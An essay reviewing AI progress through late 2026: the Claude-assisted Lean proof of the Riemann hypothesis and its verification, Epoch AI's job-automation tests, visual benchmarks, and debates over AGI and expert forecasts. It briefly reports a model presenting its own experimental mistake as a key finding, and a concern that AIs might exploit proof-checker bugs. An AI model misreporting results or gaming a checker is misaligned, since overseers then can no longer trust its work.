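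Almost all the difficulty is in the first step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they did it. They started from Stepanov's proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which uses a trick for counting points. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes at every point in a set, the set has at most 1,000 points. If it vanishes ten times over at each point, the set has at most 100. The trick uses derivatives to measure how many times over the polynomial vanishes, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

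Alpöge chose the problem, combined two ideas in a simplified version of it, and steered the work towards the matching case for whole numbers. Claude then did more and more of the work. Theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, provided a substitute for vanishing many times over, and Claude suggested chaining about √X of them together for a sum of length X. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

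### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean version is about 17 million lines of code. A written proof can skip steps its author considers obvious, but in Lean every step must follow from axioms or earlier theorems by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does.

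Within a day, volunteers had certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives answers to four questions:

- Is the statement right? Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis in a form that experts had vetted.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement? Somebody could cheat by redefining a key term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's.
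- Could a bug in Lean have let a false step through? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof too.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become so good at finding bugs that people found a cluster of them in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026. Some began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being asked. He wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

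*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another set of checks, run at the University of Waterloo. An independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which also passed.

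Computers have checked the proof much more thoroughly than people have understood it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas.

### Did a person do the hard part?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but said that people had misread it. An exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that hundreds of people or more built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have no comparable tools. The result reminded Marcus of the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing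 use of brute force that didn't lead to much else.

He is right about the guidance in this case, but other results needed much less. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

OpenAI had also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. In an October post, *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new. A new construction is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only rearrange what people have written.

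The work on the invariant subspace problem isn't well described as brute force either. A spinning globe keeps its axis in place, and the question was whether every transformation of a certain kind in infinitely many dimensions also keeps some smaller space in place. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

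Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a test. Within mathematics, this is a good reply to the suspicion that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it, but it doesn't address Marcus's worry about other fields.

The comparison with chess seems weaker, because the 1997 program could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers letters. The proof also relied less on Mathlib than it might seem. Its first version was 17 million lines long, about eight times the length of the whole library, so a model that lacks a library can apparently write much of one. But it can't create its own reliable way to find out whether a drug works or a customer is happy.

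### Whose side is the proof checker on?

The checker mattered. If each of 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting every line right would be 0.999999^17,000,000, or about 1 in 24 million. No human or machine writes even that carefully, so something has to catch the mistakes and let the writer try again. Aaronson also notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

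Models catch some mistakes without Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician at Stanford posted a colleague's 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, several people had written in about problems that AI models had helped them find. But finding some of the errors in a manuscript is much easier than guaranteeing that none remain.

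A network's reliance on symbolic software counts mostly in favor of the extreme hypothesis. Lean contains no theory of how thinking works. People built it to check proofs, and its kernel can only accept or reject a step. The ideas about what to try came from Alpöge and Claude, and nobody programmed Claude's share of them. This arrangement looks more like what Browning and LeCun expected, a network that learns to use symbols as an external tool, than like the symbol module that Marcus wanted to build into the machine.

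The result is less encouraging for those who hoped that thought could do without explicit symbols. It is also consistent with the modest view that networks are one component among several. However, mathematicians also rely on pencil and paper, and we still attribute all of the thinking to the mathematician.

Marcus's best point still holds. A program that checks answers can help a model solve problems, and developers can also use it to train the model. If that training is a large part of why models are so good at mathematics, they should be noticeably worse at work that no program can check.

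### A research group tries to replace itself

Epoch AI tested AI models on work from its own jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that a model's work meets, and at 100% Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

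*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The models' mistakes are more informative than their average scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too small a token budget in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 put far too much into a chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. The November models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and prefer their own output to better work by people. That preference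 is a serious handicap in work that a proof checker such as Lean can't verify.

Overall the models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at those that called for judgement, which fits Marcus's prediction. But the result is easy to overstate, because Epoch's staff are specialists and most adults would fail the same test. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the finding that no model passes any task partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. And if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

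### Coffee mugs and neon signs

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and tested 18 models on 544 questions that almost anyone can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

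The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Repetition alone could account for much of the drop, since a model with a 97% chance of being right each time, whose mistakes were independent, would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who wants to leave a machine unattended.

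Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so it was bound to include questions that models find hard. The visual share also depends on how many visual questions they included. But other tests had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy.

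By late 2026, the same family of AI systems could prove theorems about prime numbers but sometimes miscounted mugs. Optimists had expected nearly the reverse. Sutskever's timing argument was about perception, and they expected reasoning to come later, once researchers had added whatever was missing.

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed something similar in the 1980s, when computers could play decent draughts but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. Deep learning seemed to end that pattern in 2012.

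This doesn't refute the timing argument, which covered what people see in a tenth of a second. Finding the mugs without steam takes several glances. The trouble also doesn't seem to lie with neural networks in general. *HueManity* (2025) hid characters in patterns of coloured dots, much like a test for colour blindness. People read 99.4% of the numbers correctly, and an ordinary vision network trained for the task got 96.5%. The language models of the time did far worse.

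A more likely cause is how language models learn to process images. Much of what they learn about pictures comes from accompanying text, which rarely mentions details such as which mugs aren't steaming. If the image encoder leaves out such a detail, later reasoning can't recover it. That would explain why extra reasoning helps so little, though Kelly and colleagues' figures don't prove it.

Either way, the reasoning in these systems came largely from text rather than from their perception. The augmented hypothesis may have identified some useful ingredients, but it wrongly expected perception to come first and reasoning to develop from it.

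### Is this general intelligence already?

Months before any of these proofs, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks (February 2026) argued in *Nature* that current AI systems have general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence takes enough breadth and depth of ability. It does not require perfection or expertise in everything, standards that no human meets, and a system can have it without being similar to a human.

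The rest is an inference to the best explanation. Nobody looks inside a colleague's skull before deciding that the colleague is intelligent. We see someone hold a conversation, solve new problems and explain a joke, and a general ability explains all this better than a separate trick for each. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, which pass versions of the Turing test, solve hard problems in many fields and help with research. They also answer a list of objections, including these:

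- *The models are parrots that recombine their training data.* Then they should fail on problems nobody has published, and they often solve them.
- *They have no model of the world.* Having one means being able to tell what would happen if things were different. A language model can say what becomes of a glass dropped on a tiled floor, and of a pillow dropped in the same place.
- *They need far more data than a child.* That concerns how a system came by its abilities. Once it has them, they are no less general for having taken longer to acquire.

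The autumn proofs make the reply about parrots much stronger than it was in February. The answer about data is fair if "intelligence" means what a system can do now. Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, would say that this answer changes the subject, and neither side can settle that disagreement by citing a result.

A language model's answer about what happens to a dropped glass is weaker evidence that it represents the world internally, since its training text surely includes descriptions of dropped glasses. A small network that learned Othello provides better evidence, because when researchers changed its internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match.

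Marcus and other critics disagreed, and replies such as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* soon appeared. They mainly object that a system can match people's answers by statistical approximation, without the understanding that lets people apply their abilities in unfamiliar situations. In that case, high scores show how well the approximation fits the kind of question in the test. In November Marcus added the simpler argument that Claude wouldn't have needed Alpöge if general intelligence had arrived.

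The standard in that argument is too high, since hardly any generally intelligent person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, even with help. The objection about approximation is stronger, but critics have to say where the approximation will fail, and some of their past predictions have turned out to be wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue that a general ability best explains what current AI systems can do, but they mostly compare it with a collection of separate tricks, which is a poor explanation. Their argument also needs to address a more serious alternative, that these systems have many skills that overlap and often transfer, but are much stronger where training was plentiful and easy to mark. This would predict superb mathematics, weaker judgement about experiments and occasional trouble with everyday objects such as mugs. A uniformly general ability doesn't predict that pattern,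 though it doesn't rule it out, since people's abilities are uneven too.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes a middle position. He asks whether a model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and his answer for Fable 5.2 is "almost". He thinks the remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors. That may be nearly true for text, but the neon sign suggests he overrates the model's work with pictures. His definition also leaves out most jobs, as he acknowledges, and barely covers memory over weeks or months.

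### Which ingredient did it?

When an AI system succeeds at a task, that is excellent evidence against the claim that such systems can't do it. If a theory implies that no trained network can invent a mathematical construction, one such invention refutes the theory, regardless of how the network produced it. Failures are less decisive evidence that AI systems lack an ability, because the next model may succeed, and the system that failed may have the ability but have been given the wrong instructions or tools.

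Identifying the cause of a success is much harder. Alpöge's proof involved at least five things: a network pretrained on text, reinforcement learning, some form of memory for a long project, a proof checker (Lean) and Alpöge. Each could be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations, and the proof is evidence about only one of them. Some of the others hardly make sense, such as reinforcement learning on a network that was never trained on text. But nobody knows whether Claude would have finished the proof with a less gifted partner, or with Lean available only at the very end.

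The same goes for the augmented hypothesis. Current systems have two of its ingredients, a kind of episodic memory and learning mostly from unlabelled text. They also use reinforcement learning, answers written by contractors and a great deal of software, which are not part of the hypothesis. So we can't conclude from their success that memory and unsupervised learning were enough, or from their trouble with pictures that either was the wrong thing to add. Testing this requires changing one ingredient and holding the rest fixed, as ARC Prize did when it ran the same model with and without its earlier reasoning. The developers are best placed to run such comparisons on their largest models, but they publish few.

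## What experts expected and how their predictions fared

There are few controlled comparisons, so people often turn to expert opinion. In a much-cited survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### What the 76% were asked

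The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19%, or about 90 people, in corporate research, which produces nearly all the largest models. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people. Those who answered the AGI questions may also have had stronger views than those who skipped them.

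Press reports made the result sound more specific than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76% to all 475 respondents and replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. TechSpot narrowed the phrase to adding computing power and data to current models. The published wording was broader, since by March 2025 current approaches included models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing and systems that combined neural networks with search and symbolic software.

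Respondents who had only next-word prediction in mind made a much weaker claim than those who included all of that. Someone who expected AGI within three years with the help of one good new idea could also have answered "very unlikely". The finding also has no deadline, so little that has happened since could prove the majority wrong, especially as developers have kept changing their methods while scaling them up.

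Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the year was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events are nearly the same, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

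Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of AAAI's members also did not think neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. When AAAI asked what percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half. It is unclear what half would mean, since Claude working with the proof assistant Lean could be called either half symbolic or a network with a tool.

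The panel of 24 researchers behind the report also listed what the systems of the time lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured episodic memory like a person's, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Advocates of the augmented hypothesis thought similar abilities were missing ten years earlier. Since the report, AI systems have become far better at long plans, but they still rely on notes and long inputs to remember anything new.

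### Predictions from the optimists

Geoffrey Hinton made an unusually clear prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay by Gary Marcus, reported a few months after the deadline that machines had not replaced any radiologists. The consensus was that people and machines complemented each other.

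Hinton was wrong, although Marcus's evidence doesn't quite match the prediction, which was that networks would do *better* than radiologists. By 2020 a Google network had outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms in one study. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if machines would soon do the whole job. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about the direction, but we can't score that prediction without a date.

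Marcus also scorned a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had predicted that within five years, computer programs "that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. He was right about the two tasks, since language models were doing both long before the March 2026 deadline, but whether they think is the central question in the debate.

Two forecasts from AI companies are still open. In April, Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that DeepMind thought very powerful systems could arrive by 2030, and Anthropic thought they could arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic had told the US government that such systems would, among other things, match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Claude has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but the claim is harder to defend for most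 disciplines, because no model has fully met the standard for an employee on any of Epoch AI's tasks. DeepMind's forecast is safer but less informative, because saying that something could happen by 2030 allows for it not happening.

### Predictions from the sceptics

Rohrer, in *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, a conference talk from 2016, named four things that people could do and deep networks couldn't, or could do only badly:

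- Switching context. A self-driving car trained in the United States would need more than a five-minute lesson before it could drive in Britain.
- Planning. Networks were superb at Atari games in which the current screen determined the right move, but awful at those that required a series of actions.
- Generalisation. Networks could find a pattern anywhere in an image, but they did not recognise that two things were alike if their pixels looked different.
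- Adaptation. Rohrer wanted a test in which a machine practises on some tasks and then faces a completely new one.

This was a fair description of the networks of 2016, but the "can't" in the title has held up poorly. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It didn't use tree search, which Rohrer had ruled out as help from outside the network, and it succeeded partly because its episodic memory rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar screens. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are close to the test of adaptation that Rohrer asked for, and GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of them efficiently when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Rohrer, who said he wanted to start an argument, set no deadline, so his strongest claim could be refuted but never confirmed.

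Marcus's 2022 essay is easier to check because it was about the present. He wrote that deep learning might already be running into limits, and that models larger than GPT-3 were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 continued a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice by having the person drink the mixture and die. He also cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

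ChatGPT came out eight months after Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and GPT-4 a year after it, with large improvements in reasoning and common sense, so deep learning had not hit a wall in March 2022. Marcus could cite the years after GPT-4, when OpenAI's base models hardly improved, but that stall began later, and reinforcement learning kept the models' scores rising throughout. He was right that truthfulness would remain a problem. He was also partly right that AI would need symbols, since the most impressive proofs depend on Lean, a formal proof language, although he had wanted symbols built into the AI itself. He hedged his claims with "may" and "perhaps" in the essay, though not in its title.

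### Was the transformer a breakthrough?

The author who objected in 2017 that networks learn percepts but not concepts predicted that any strong AI within about a hundred years would come from a conceptual breakthrough, not merely from larger, slightly modified versions of existing deep learning. The author cited neural networks themselves and backpropagation as examples of major advances, and LSTMs, convolutional networks and neural Turing machines as examples of minor ones. The author also thought AI was very unlikely to succeed without at least minor advances.

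That last claim has held up well, because nobody got today's results just by enlarging the networks of 2016. Developers added the transformer, which appeared later in 2017, and then long stages of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the main forecast depends on how large these two advances were.

The transformer had enormous effects. Hinton called it a conceptual breakthrough in the 2020 interview where he said deep learning would "be able to do everything", and he added that the field would need quite a few more like it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also use the transformer as their example of a breakthrough in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on artificial superintelligence. They contrast it with the many incremental changes that account for most of the gains in efficiency.

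By the standard of the 2017 list, however, the transformer was a minor advance. Like the LSTM, it is a new way to arrange a network, and it still learns by backpropagation. It looks things up in essentially the same way as the neural Turing machine, which is listed as minor. Reinforcement learning on checked answers is even harder to count as a major advance, because the training method and the pretrained networks both already existed, although it was surprising how well they worked together.

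The forecast was therefore wrong if today's systems have general cognition or slightly better ones will, because minor advances were enough. It will be right if general cognition requires something like the ability to keep learning for years, and if that ability takes an idea as important as backpropagation. But its author can't count the transformer as the predicted breakthrough without moving it from one list to the other.

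In 2017, the author also doubted that networks would learn on their own how to represent objects and concepts before people understood how to do it. Yet the Othello network developed an internal representation of the board, and language models developed roles for the items in a pattern, years before anyone discovered these representations.

### A proof nine years early

Just before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced in November 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected one in 2035. In July, their forecast had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

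If forecasters gave even odds of a proof by 2035 and thought it equally likely to come at any time, they gave it about a 0.8% chance of appearing in any 40-day window. Claude did worse when asked about a 40-day window in which the proof did appear, putting the chance at 0.05% and calling any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

Competent forecasters can miss a single result of this size, because with enough famous problems, one will occasionally be resolved early. But the Unique Games Conjecture and the invariant subspace problem were also resolved within the same two months, so it is much more likely that most people had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than that they were unlucky three times.

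Forecasters may since have overcorrected. On one prediction market, the chance that somebody would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction. The traders had learned that AI could solve one extremely hard problem, but they could infer little from that about how much harder P versus NP was.

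### How leading figures have moved

Google DeepMind has become more confident that AGI is near. In September 2026 it launched an institute to discuss the consequences of AGI, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, summed up the company's view as "AGI is close". The institute's site presents an introduction by Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis with the words "As we near AGI". By November, the institute was publishing essays on what would follow AGI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) gives four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

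Scaling is only one route among several, and Genewein and his colleagues had explained some of their doubts about it in the longer report that June. They estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computation by about 11 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to ten. The effect on ability is much harder to predict. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, tenfold growth produces only one step a year. Genewein and his colleagues think AGI may come within a decade or less, but also that the current paradigm may reach its limits by 2030.

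Alexander Lerchner and his co-authors on a Google DeepMind report do not expect scaling current methods to be enough even for AGI, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*. They mention continual learning as one of the additions researchers are trying. Lerchner suspects that current systems are good at recombining concepts people already have but lack a way to discover new ones. He argues that a model trained on pre-Newtonian science would struggle to arrive at general relativity, even with as much data as today's models get.

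Companies that consider AGI close expect to invent new methods along the way, so their researchers might well have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's survey question. The survey therefore conflicts with the companies' forecasts much less than the headlines suggested.

Other experts have changed their views in different directions. Richard Sutton, whose bitter lesson many people read as an argument for scaling, now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital, though it isn't obvious how that fraction would be measured. Ilya Sutskever, once the most confident advocate of large networks, now expects new ideas to matter more than scale. Brenden Lake, whose 2017 "jump" test exposed a weakness in neural networks, had become optimistic about them by 2025.

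These changes carry some weight, particularly when people contradict their own earlier arguments. Researchers know where the methods they have tried failed, so their opinions are good evidence about the remaining problems but much weaker evidence about methods nobody has tried yet. Employees of the leading companies have seen unreleased models, which gives them an advantage over most academics, but their employers benefit when investors believe that AGI is near.

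### Definitions that move

Both sides can also avoid being wrong by changing what they mean by general intelligence. When Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that it had already arrived, they started with a common definition: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noticed that they later dismissed the need for a body as a human-centred bias. But their definition was based on what humans can do, which arguably includes controlling a body, and leaving out tasks that machines do badly makes it easier to claim that AGI has arrived.

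In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that good output is never enough by itself to show intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces that output. A gigantic table with a suitable reply to every possible message could hold a conversation as well as a person, but nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a reasonable view of what intelligence is, but it makes no prediction about what machines will be able to do, so sceptics who hold it can accept any achievement by a machine without changing their minds.

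Forecasts about particular tasks don't have this problem. For example, nobody could redefine the Riemann hypothesis if someone proved it. General cognition covers many tasks, so anyone who forecasts it has to say in advance which ones count, how well a machine must do them and how much help it may have. Hinton didn't specify these things when he said deep learning would do everything, and neither did Marcus when he said AI really needed "genuine comprehension".
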